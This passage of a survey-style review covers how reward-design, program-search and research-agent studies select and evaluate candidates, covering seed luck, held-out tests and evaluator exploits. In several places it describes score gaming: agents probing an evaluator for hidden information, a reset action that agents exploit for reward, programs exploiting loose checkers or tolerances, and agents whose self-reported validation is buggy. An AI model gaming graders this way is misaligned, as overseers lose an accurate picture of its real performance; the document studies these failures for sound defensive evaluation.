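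*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) presents a scheme for auditing agent benchmarks that also distinguishes how strongly an agent optimizes against the evaluator. Tuning on visible feedback counts as misleading only if there is evidence that the agent fitted the graded labels directly or inflated its score through a shortcut. The scheme has a category for agents that infer hidden information from an evaluator's responses, and a further label for those that build a mechanism to do so, such as systematic probing.

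## How reward-design papers select and evaluate reward functions

A search over reward functions needs at least one training run to score each candidate, so most searches use only one or a few runs per candidate. The scores therefore depend heavily on the random seed, and how far the final result can be trusted depends on what produces the scores and how the researchers measure the winning reward function afterwards.

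### What ranks the candidates

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 14 published methods in a common format. Twelve of them revise rewards using feedback from trained policies:

| What ranks the candidate rewards | Methods |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own signal | Eureka, DrEureka, ROSKA, R\*, RF-Agent, LaRes, LIMEN, REvolve (as BIRD runs it) |
| A vision-language model's score | RDA |
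| A language model's preferences between policies | Gran Turismo |
| Nothing (they revise rewards without ranking them) | CARD, Text2Reward |

REvolve originally had people compare videos of two policies, then used Elo, the rating system for chess players, to turn their choices into each reward function's fitness score. BIRD runs an automated variant from the REvolve paper that uses the benchmark's signal instead, so it tests REvolve's search method but not its human ratings.

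RDA uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to divide the instruction into subtasks and score still frames of each policy against them. The method built for the racing game Gran Turismo uses one model to describe pairs of clips and another to pick the better driver. A statistical model then converts these choices into a ranking, and a person comments on the winner.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which has no predefined fitness function. Language models write reward functions from a written description of the system and the task, the software trains a policy with each one, and the models then invent the performance metrics that rank the results. Users don't have to design a metric, but the reward and the metric come from the same description, so a misreading of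 the task could affect both. Cardenoso and Caarls also report that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Because the results vary so much, a fresh test of the winner is particularly important.

Grading a method on a benchmark score is less circular if the method never used that score during its search. Some seed luck can still remain, because a video judge will tend to prefer a policy that happened to train unusually well, and that policy will also score high on the benchmark.

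### Eureka's final test

Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches on each of 29 simulated robot tasks. Each search tried 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, for up to 400 candidates per task, and scored each candidate on one PPO run. For the final test, they trained five policies with each final reward function, took the best of ten checkpoints (versions of the policy saved at fixed intervals) from each run, and averaged the five results. They tested the benchmarks' expert-written reward functions the same way.

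The paper does not list its seeds, but it describes the five runs as independent, so they should remove most of the effect of lucky seeds on the search score. Taking the best checkpoint still inflates the scores somewhat, especially for rewards whose scores fluctuate more. All the reward functions got the same number of checkpoints, but Eureka's average training curve was less smooth than that of the human-written rewards. If ten equally good checkpoints fluctuated independently by 4 points under one reward and 2 under another, their best scores would be about 6 and 3 points too high. However, the researchers used PPO settings tuned for the human-written rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage.

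A remark in the appendix suggests that, except in one ablation, the paper reports the best of the five searches instead of their average. If Ma and colleagues chose that search by its search score, the five new runs still fairly test whether the score was due to lucky seeds. If they chose it by its result on the new runs, that result is also a search score. With the 15-point variation between seeds from Section 1's example, the best of five equally good reward functions would then score about 8 points too high. The human baseline had only one reward function per task, so it could not gain from such a choice.

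Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, which is 24 of 29. In their results section, 24 is the number of tasks on which Eureka did better than *or as well as* the human reward. The average improvement was 52%, after they limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results would not dominate.

The final test uses the same fitness function as the search, so it cannot reveal an instrument gap, but a separate experiment suggests that there was one. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by replacing Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's written comments. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and the best original Eureka policy. The fitness function measured only forward progress, but a large majority of the students preferred the policy trained with human comments,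 which ran a little slower. The experiment compared only two policies on one task, so it doesn't show how often fitness and human preference disagree.

Task descriptions can be wrong too. The task DoorCloseInward is officially described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. The fitness functions appear to match the names instead. A search that ranks by fitness can recover from such an error because rewards that teach the wrong behaviour score badly, whereas a judge that relied on the description would prefer those rewards.

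### What BIRD ranks by and what it reports

BIRD compares six published methods on 21 tasks from four suites. Ten are robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and five are Gym MuJoCo tasks such as hopping and balancing a pole. Four are from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person with activities such as eating and brushing teeth, and two are from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls. Most searches train 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. BIRD repeats every search ten times per task on Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo, and five times per task on the other two suites.

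The paper defines a supervised method as one that uses the benchmark score during the search. In the main comparison, this was only true on Meta-World. On the other suites, the supervised methods ranked candidates by the total reference reward that their policies collected, and the researchers reported a different score:

| Suite | Supervised methods rank by | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Success flag | Success flag |
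| Gym MuJoCo | Reference reward, typically for speed with little effort | Distance travelled, time balanced or distance from a target |
| Assistax | Reference reward for closeness to the target, contact force and other terms | Share of steps with the tool on target and suitable contact force |
| HumanoidBench | Reference reward for posture, speed and low effort | Forward speed and, for crawling, time inside the tunnel |

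Evaluating the final result with a different score from the one used in the search helps only with errors that the two scores do not share. On HumanoidBench, for example, both scores depend on forward speed, so neither would penalise a fast but dangerous gait.

It's also unclear whether the final scores come from new training runs. A table of settings lists a "final retrain" of the chosen reward, but the paper never describes one, and its task-by-task results show the score of the policy that each search would return. Without retraining, lucky seeds would inflate the selected policies' scores. On Meta-World, this would favour supervised methods, which choose policies by the same score used to evaluate them, over RDA, which chooses by video. Repeating the search ten times makes the average more precise but, as Section 2 showed, does not remove the inflation.

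The methods also differ in what they produce. RDA starts training each new policy from the best policy found so far, while most of the others start from scratch. By the fifth round, an RDA policy may have trained for five million steps under several reward functions, compared with one million under a single reward function for a Eureka policy. The score fairly describes the RDA policy, but training a new robot with only the last reward function might give a worse result.

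Among the six published methods, REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. The other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, and found that only four clearly helped. If none of the 30 had any effect, about 0.75 of them would still have a 95% interval entirely above zero by chance. Four is well above that, though one of them could still be due to chance.

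One of the four selects the checkpoint where the policy's own training reward is highest. This adds no circularity to the benchmark score, because the selection doesn't use that score. Scoring each reward by its policy's best benchmark result during training, as Eureka does in BIRD, had no clear benefit.

### A recipe tuned on four tasks

Starting from RDA, the BIRD researchers then tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, with three to seven seeds each, and stopped when one beat RDA by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They called that configuration ERA-U. Like RDA, it ranks rewards with a vision-language model, so its reward search doesn't use the benchmark score. But the researchers used benchmark scores to choose ERA-U itself.

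ERA-U's advantage of 0.21 over RDA on those four tasks is therefore a search score. The other 23 configurations ranged from 0.17 below RDA to 0.15 above it. ERA-U also trained 40 policies per search, while most of the others trained 24 to 30, so part of its lead over them may come from training more policies.

ERA-S uses the same recipe with the supervised ranking signal in place of the vision-language model, and the researchers did no further tuning for it. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded the four tuning tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks they said they had used during development. This is good evidence that the recipe works on tasks it was not tuned on, and much better than the original lead of 0.21.

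Some of the 14 remaining tasks may not be fully held out, though. The experiment on 30 design choices used four of them (window-close, window-open, Hopper and Reacher), and ERA-U includes the choice that helped most clearly in that experiment. If that result influenced the recipe, a stricter test would exclude these four tasks as well, leaving ten.

The test also evaluates the search method rather than any particular reward function. ERA-U wrote new reward functions for each excluded task and trained policies on that same task. Its success shows that the method can be used on other tasks, but not that a reward function written for one task would work on another.

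### What human raters saw

To compare the scores with human judgement, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Rank correlations between completion ratings and the automatic score varied widely:

| Suite | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval |
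|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

For HumanoidBench, the automatic score in this study was the reference reward, not the speed-based score from the main comparison. The low correlation is therefore evidence against using the reference reward for selection, as the supervised methods did. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward required for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reference reward itself is at fault, not only the strange policies that reinforcement learning happened to find.

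An automatic score that correlates poorly with human ratings is not always the worse measure. On Assistax, raters gave an average completion score of 0.45, compared with 0.24 from the benchmark. The camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the person, while the benchmark measured contact force directly. One policy for scratching an itch earned a high reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Neither a video nor the reference reward was an adequate check on that policy, but a limit on contact force would have rejected it.

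The two raters agreed well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83 on 24 clips both had seen, but less well about naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54 on 17 clips. Both knew the study's purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. Their unanimous view of the nine humanoid policies is easier to accept than fine distinctions between robot-arm movements, because frantic flailing is easy to tell from normal walking.

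The vision-language judge did worse on good policies than on poor ones. On low-scoring policies, its completion ratings were about as close to the automatic score as human ratings were, but on high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that uses this judge may stall as its policies improve, because the ratings no longer identify the best one. Claude Opus 5 was the judge and also wrote the reward functions, and the researchers did not test other models in either role.

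### A reward measured three times

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) kept search, re-evaluation and final testing separate, with different seeds for each. The tasks were MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves through rooms and handles keys, doors and boxes. Besides the reward for solving the puzzle, each candidate rewarded the agent for satisfying four simulated needs: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box.

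Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. It grows at a fixed rate, which may be zero, and falls when the corresponding event occurs. With a weight $w_k$ for each need, the total drive and the reward at each step are

$$V(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}).$$

A candidate is a set of twelve numbers that specify each need's weight, relief per event and growth rate. If the weights are positive, the agent earns a reward whenever an event reduces its needs.

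Two searches tried 120 candidates each. One was a random search, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser that adapts to earlier scores. The score was the agent's average success rate over the whole of training, so it rewarded fast learning as well as good final performance. Metoyer published the plan for both searches and all later tests before any search results existed. The plan had these stages:

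1. Train with every candidate on two tasks, using three seeds per task.
2. Train with the top three candidates from each search on ten new seeds per task, and keep the best from each.
3. Train with the two winners on twenty new seeds per task.

The scores below are averages over the two tasks.

| Candidate | Search | Re-evaluation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | |
| CMA-ES 113 (winner) | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
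| CMA-ES 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | |
| Random search 57 (winner) | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |
| Random search 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | |
| Random search 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist, but re-evaluation reversed this completely. Candidate 113's score fell by 0.096 and then hardly changed in the final test. Reporting its search score would have overstated its performance by about a sixth. Re-evaluation also changed which CMA-ES candidate won, although the gap between candidate 113 (0.596) and candidate 92 (0.587) is too small to establish that 113 was better.

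The falls in score are consistent with the winner's curse, but Metoyer points out that it doesn't explain why the scores of all three random-search finalists rose. The re-evaluation used different seeds, which may have suited some rewards better than others, and the runs used different types of processor, which added noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation. Candidate 113's fall is about 1.5 standard errors, judging by the variation between seeds in the final test, so it could also be chance.

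Section 2's formulas suggest why the CMA-ES finalists might fall further. CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around earlier winners, so they tend to be close in true quality, and luck has more influence on which one comes first. Random candidates differ much more, and most scored far below the finalists, so the best scores probably reflected real differences more. This could explain a smaller fall for random search, but not a rise.

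The random-search winner's score fell by 0.051 in the final test. Metoyer had chosen it from three finalists whose re-evaluation scores were within 0.013 of each other, so a little luck was enough to decide the choice. The CMA-ES winner scored 0.082 higher than the random-search winner in the search, 0.037 lower on re-evaluation and 0.012 higher in the final test. Neither of the planned tests on the two search tasks found the CMA-ES winner significantly better. Metoyer warns that one winner from each search is not enough to compare the two search methods.

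### A new task and a reset button

Metoyer also tested the winning reward functions on KeyCorridorS3R2, a multi-door puzzle that neither search had used, by training new agents with each one. The test therefore measures whether the reward function transfers, not whether a trained agent does.

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
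| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Puzzle reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Puzzle reward and a novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES winner beat the random-search winner by 0.159 on the held-out task, a clear difference across twenty seeds that the search tasks had not shown. It also did far better on the held-out task than the puzzle reward alone, so its advantage was not limited to the two tasks used to select it.

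The hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier work did even better on the held-out task, but it had an advantage there because its pickup need responded only to keys and its door need only to the door that was locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where those two needs responded to any pickup and any door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES winner. The ranking of the rewards therefore depends on the task, and, as Metoyer also cautions, a single held-out task cannot establish how a reward would do on others.

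In the last test, Metoyer gave agents on DoorKey-8x8 an extra action that set all their needs to zero at no cost. The formula shows what this does to the reward. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})\right] = V(h_0) - V(h_T).$$

All four weights of the CMA-ES winner are positive, so this sum can't exceed $V(h_0)$, which is 0.64. An agent that presses the button on the first step collects the full 0.64 immediately. The needs for pickups, drops and doors do not grow back under this reward, so those events earn no reward for the rest of the episode, and the agent loses the guidance that had helped it solve the puzzle.

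With the button, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds that learned to solve the puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The 0.136 rate is worse than the 0.286 that agents achieved with the puzzle reward alone, although those agents used different seeds. Before running this test, Metoyer had used the reward's weights to predict that success would collapse.

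Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would. The fall in success is therefore much better evidence of harm than the number of presses.

Neither more seeds nor the held-out puzzle would have exposed this weakness, because the button was absent from both. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward. The final test would then need a different exploit, because the search could have adapted to those already included.

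### Another learner, reward distance and real robots

The available checks on a winning reward function differ in the faults they can find:

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain success or failure in new training runs | Seed luck, and rewards that encourage activity without success | Harmful behaviour that still counts as success |
| A new task | Fit to the tasks used in the search | Exploits absent from both sets of tasks |
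| Another learning algorithm | Fit to one algorithm and its settings | Errors in the fitness function |
| Human ratings of videos | Unnatural or visibly unsafe behaviour | Forces and other quantities that are hard to see |
| Trials on a real robot | Errors in the simulator | Rare failures, because trials are usually few |
| Distance from a reference reward | How much two reward functions disagree | Whether a reward trains a good policy |

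Plain success is easy to interpret but gives less information per run. On Metoyer's held-out task, the CMA-ES winner solved the puzzle with 4 of 20 seeds and the random-search winner with none. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the average success rate during training clearly separated the two.

A reward function can also be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, and then fail with another algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), a study of how experts adjust rewards by hand, showed this experimentally. According to Ma and colleagues, 92% of the researchers and practitioners in a survey by Booth and colleagues designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the results suboptimal.

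An automated search can overfit in the same way, since it tests all its candidates with one algorithm. Ma and colleagues used the same version of PPO for the search and the final test, and Metoyer used a single PPO configuration throughout. BIRD uses a modest version of PPO for Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. Its ranking of methods may therefore matter less to someone with a better learner. Retraining a few winners with another algorithm would test directly for this overfitting. The test matters most if the product is a reward function for others to use, since a team that only wants one trained policy can keep the algorithm that produced it.

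Comparing reward functions without training a policy would be much cheaper, and EPIC is a distance designed for this. It first removes *potential-based shaping*, which consists of bonuses of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. Such bonuses can change how quickly an agent learns but not which policy is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of movements and converts it to a distance:

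$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the best reward functions from four methods had an average distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward on Meta-World, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.92 to 0.82. Random reward functions had a distance of 0.65. The language models had therefore written reward functions close to the hidden reference, but further rounds of search did not bring the functions closer. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten.

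The near-zero correlation with task success mentioned in Section 1 is for EPIC distance. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on Gym MuJoCo. A likely reason is that EPIC ignores shaping, which a policy trained for only a million steps may depend on heavily. The researchers also measured the distance on movements by an already competent policy, which reveals little about how a reward guides a policy early in training. EPIC can still help check whether a search has merely rediscovered a known reward, but it cannot replace training a policy.

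When the goal is good behaviour on a real robot, the most direct check is to run trials on one. DrEureka extends Eureka to include such trials. It prompts a language model for rewards that produce stable, smooth motion, finds the range of simulated physics in which the resulting policy still succeeds, and has the model write several training setups within that range. The researchers then compare the policies trained with these setups on the real robot, which exposes simulator errors that no simulated test can detect. But if they also use this comparison to choose a policy, the chosen policy needs new trials on the robot.

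## How searches for programs, agents and algorithms are evaluated

A search over reward functions must score its candidates using noisy training runs. In some searches for mathematical objects, the score measures the goal exactly, so reporting the winning score as the final result is not circular.

### Cap sets: a score that only needs checking

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. Each prompt contains two of the better programs so far, and the model tries to improve on them. The published results took around a million samples.

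One of the targets was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to zero when 3 counts as 0. Equivalently, no three lie on a line. The goal is to find the largest possible cap set, whose exact size is known only for up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

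An ordinary computer can check this claim almost instantly. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one further point would complete a line. If none of those further points is in the set, the set is a cap set, no matter how many programs failed before this one. All three terms from Section 1 are zero, because repeating the check gives the same answer, eight dimensions is the whole problem, and the number of points is what mathematicians want to know. Taking the best of a million candidates does no harm, because without noise the highest score belongs to the best candidate.

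Such a result needs verification, preferably with independently written code, and a held-out set would add nothing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) likewise argues that a reliable verifier's acceptance of a program or proof is strong evidence in itself, but that this approach only works in fields that have such a verifier.

However, the check proves only that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points. It doesn't rule out a set of 513 or show how often FunSearch would find one of 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several experiments on some problems to get their best results. That is fine when the goal is to find a construction, but measuring the search's reliability requires the results of all the runs.

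Exact scores also make tiny improvements meaningful. In a related problem, how fast cap sets can grow with dimension, FunSearch raised the proven lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. This gain of 0.0004 is certain because the bound is proven, but on a noisy benchmark it would be indistinguishable from luck.

### Bin packing: exact scores on a sample of cases

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. The evaluator runs each program on a set of item sequences and combines the results into one score.

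The bins a packing rule uses can be counted as exactly as the points in a cap set, but the rule is useful only if it works on future sequences. Its score can partly reflect how well it fits the particular sequences used in the search, so the researchers had to test the winning rules on new ones. If someone claimed that a cap-set program built large cap sets in every dimension, the 512 points would still be valid, but the claim about other dimensions would also need a proof or further tests.

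### Loose checkers and numerical tolerances

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to evolve programs for mathematics and computing. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator that AlphaEvolve uses as its fitness function. The search can therefore exploit bugs in the evaluator, like those described in Section 4.

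*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, lists "meaningless progress" among the difficulties. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but a program can still get a high score, for example by returning a type of data the evaluator does not expect.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) gives an example from geometry. Mathematicians can simplify a singularity, a point where a shape is not smooth, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking that improves at every step. In the first few AlphaEvolve runs, some ranking functions used the number of exceptional divisors, the surfaces or curves that the blow-ups had introduced so far. That number can simply track how many steps have been taken, so a ranking based on it would appear to improve even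 if the singularity did not get simpler.

Even without the clock, the score is inexact because the evaluator simulates blow-ups on only a finite list of singularities, and the mathematical goal covers all of them. A high-scoring ranking function is therefore a conjecture that still needs a proof.

Numerical tolerances can cause a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a search places 26 circles in a square of side 1 to maximise the sum of their radii. To allow for rounding, the checker accepts overlaps of up to a millionth, both between circles and across the edge of the square. An optimiser can then enlarge every radius by half a millionth and gain 0.000013 without finding a better arrangement. That gain is too small to matter if the new result beats the previous record by 0.001, but it could account for a lead of 0.00001. To check, the evaluator can shrink every radius by a millionth,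 which removes all permitted overlaps, and recalculate the sum. Any remaining lead is real, apart from rounding errors in this final check, which exact arithmetic can rule out.

### Perceived and actual medals on MLE-bench

Agents that build machine-learning models have no exact verifier. They choose among their solutions by validation score, and the benchmark grades the final one on a hidden test. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance the agents lose because the two scores differ.

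The researchers used the 22 easier competitions of MLE-bench, the Kaggle benchmark whose leaderboard dispute Section 6 described. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. A language model drafted solutions, repaired faulty ones, improved working ones and, in one version, combined two. Each solution's fitness was its average score in five-fold cross-validation. The researchers compared a greedy search, which always works on the best solution so far, with an evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends time on less promising branches. Every agent submitted the solution with the highest validation score.

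Toledo and colleagues plotted two medal rates for AIDE, an earlier greedy agent, over the 24 hours, averaged over 20 seeds. The perceived rate, based on the agent's own validation scores, kept rising, while the actual rate, based on the hidden test, levelled off and then fell slightly. Someone who saw only the agent's scores would have concluded that the search was still making progress.

The researchers then let the agents use test scores, which a real contestant could not do. When the agents used test scores both to guide the search and to choose the final solution, the medal rate rose by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary search, 15 for the researchers' own greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE. When they used validation scores to guide the search and test scores only to choose the final solution, the gain was 9 to 11.6 points, though the paper's introduction gives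 9 to 13.

Most of the loss came from the choice of final solution. Choosing it by test score closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of the gap for the greedy agents. The searches had produced better solutions than the ones submitted, but these could not be identified from their validation scores.

No agent could achieve the 9 to 13 points in practice, because it would need the test scores. Even with them, its medal rate would be a search score, inflated by the winner's curse. Choosing with one half of the test examples and grading with the other half would remove most of that inflation.

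A remedy the researchers suggest has the same problem. If an agent submits its top three solutions by validation score and only the best test result counts, performance rises by about 10%. A contest that accepts several entries would allow this, but a user who has to deploy one model would still not know which of the three to pick.

The study also shows why researchers should rerun their baselines. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in their own software with the same language model, o1-preview, its medal rate rose from the published 35.2% to 45.9%. This 10.7-point gain is larger than their best new agent's 8-point improvement over the AIDE baseline.

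### What the follow-up changed

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026) argued that the falling test scores came mainly from unreliable evaluation. In the earlier setup, each solution included its own validation code and reported its own score. Solutions could split the data differently, and a bug could produce a perfect validation score.

The new agent, AIRA2, uses one fixed split of the labelled data. Agents train on 80%, a separate program scores their solutions on another 10% (the search set) to guide the search, and the last 10% (the selection set) is used only to choose the final submission. The agents see the scores from the search set but not its labels, and they see nothing from the selection set.

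The evaluation covered 30 competitions, with three seeds each. The main measure was percentile rank, the share of human contestants that the agent would have beaten. Standard errors were about 4 points.

| Evaluation during the search | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences are 13.0 and 18.4 points in the paper's text, but 15.0 and 19.7 in its results table. With either set of figures, more time helped only the agents with fixed evaluation.

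Choosing the final solution with the search set gave nearly the same results as choosing it with the untouched selection set. Test performance kept rising, whereas choosing by the search set should have given steadily worse results if the agents had been fitting their solutions to that set. This is good evidence against serious overfitting within 72 hours, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that it could become a problem with more computation.

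The comparison introduced the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring together, so it does not show which change helped most. A fixed split probably helped because, as in Section 2, noise that all solutions share does not affect their ranking. The result is consistent with the finding in Section 5 that new splits can improve hyperparameter tuning, because every candidate there went through the same evaluation code.

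AIRA2's lead over other agents is harder to interpret. Its strongest version reached a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for Cobra Agent, but it used eight GPUs while Cobra Agent used one. Cobra Agent won medals in more of its runs (78.9% compared with 72.2%), so which system ranks higher depends on the measure.

### EliteTable: 100 new episodes after the search

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) searched for programs that control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander and a racing car. A language model wrote new programs, edited good ones and combined them, while a table kept the ten best. Each search had ten generations of 50 candidates, and Farmer ran ten searches on each of six tasks.

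A program's search score was its average over ten episodes with seeds 0 to 9. After each search finished, Farmer tested the winner of every generation on 100 episodes with seeds 1000 to 1099. These results did not affect which programs the model wrote, which the table kept or when the search stopped. Farmer also avoided seeds 100 to 199, having already looked at results from them in a pilot study.

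The table gives scores on the 100 new episodes. The first two columns are medians over the ten searches, and the third is the median of the ten within-search changes. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | First generation's winner | Final winner | Median change | Searches that improved | Final winners that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
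| MountainCar | −119.2 | −107.1 | +7.4 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Acrobot | −94.8 | −101.5 | −6.4 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| LunarLander | −39.0 | 214.0 | +189.3 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| BipedalWalker | −39.3 | −7.7 | +42.3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CarRacing | 206.7 | 691.8 | +507.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In four tasks, all ten searches improved on new episodes, which would be very unlikely by chance. CartPole had no room for improvement because the first generation already reached the maximum.

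On Acrobot, the search scores rose, but six of the ten final winners did worse on new episodes than the first generation's winners, and four did better. This looks like the overtuning in Section 2, although chance is enough to explain it. The 95% interval for the median change runs from −18.6 to +8.0. Judged by the search scores alone, Acrobot would have looked like another success.

The design shows that the programs improved, but not that evolution caused the improvement. The final winner is the best of up to 500 candidates and the first generation's winner is the best of 50, so the gain could come from choosing among more programs. Farmer did not compare EliteTable with a search that writes 500 unrelated programs and keeps the best, and says that such comparisons are still needed.

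### Search-value credit: one program from each search

*From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) tested programs on larger problems as well as new ones. The searches produced rules for four optimisation problems: finding a short tour of several cities, planning delivery routes, online bin packing, and orienteering, which means collecting as much prize as possible on a tour of limited length.

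A language model wrote the rules and was trained further during the search. The proposed method, search-value credit, rewards the model for each program the search keeps, and rewards it more if the search is likely to reuse that program as a starting point. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with five alternatives, including a model with no further training. They ran seven searches per problem for each method, with 2,000 responses per search.

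The researchers selected the valid program with the highest search score from each search for the final test, which used new cases of several sizes. They did not switch to another program after seeing the results. They treated each search as one observation, so a comparison of methods here is based on seven pairs of searches.

Search-value credit had the best average search score on three of the four problems. Its closest rival in the paper's analysis was Tail-weighted, which concentrates the reward on unusually good programs. The table shows search-value credit's advantage over Tail-weighted on new cases, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour search-value credit, and the units differ between problems.

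| Problem | 50 locations | 200 locations |
|---|---|---|
| City tours | +0.015 (0.004 to 0.027) | +0.058 (−0.044 to 0.160) |
| Delivery routes | +0.08 (−0.15 to 0.31) | +5.10 (−5.64 to 15.84) |
| Orienteering | +0.01 (−0.42 to 0.45) | −5.13 (−14.78 to 4.53) |

Only one of these intervals excludes zero. The large advantage on 200-location delivery routes is partly due to one very poor Tail-weighted program. In orienteering, search-value credit was slightly ahead at the size used in the search. At 200 locations, it collected about 9% less prize, and its average was lower than those of all five alternatives. In bin packing, it had the best average of the six methods on four of the six test sets.

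The one clear result is on city tours, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that results on city tours had influenced their choice of reward formula. Although the final test used new cities, the formula had been selected partly on the same problem, much as ERA-U had been selected partly on four robot tasks (Section 7). The three other problems are a fairer test of the formula, and they provide only weak evidence that it beats Tail-weighted.

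### How Harness-Delta Attribution splits a gain

A language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Several recent systems improve an agent by rewriting the harness while the model stays fixed. One model, the executor, attempts the tasks, and another, the proposer, reads the results and edits the harness. A higher score may come from a better harness, a trick that only works on the benchmark, or letting the executor make more attempts.

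Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these causes. Let $S(H_0)$ be the score of the original harness and $S(\hat H)$ that of the evolved one. The method works as follows:

1. Test whether the gain $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$ is statistically significant, and stop if it is not.
2. Give the original harness as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. Call this version $H_0^{\text{scale}}$.
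3. Search the evolved harness for tricks that depend on the benchmark, and disable them with the smallest possible changes. Call this version $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$.
4. Calculate the three parts of the gain:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overfitting} &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),\\
\text{extra computation} &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).
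\end{aligned}$$

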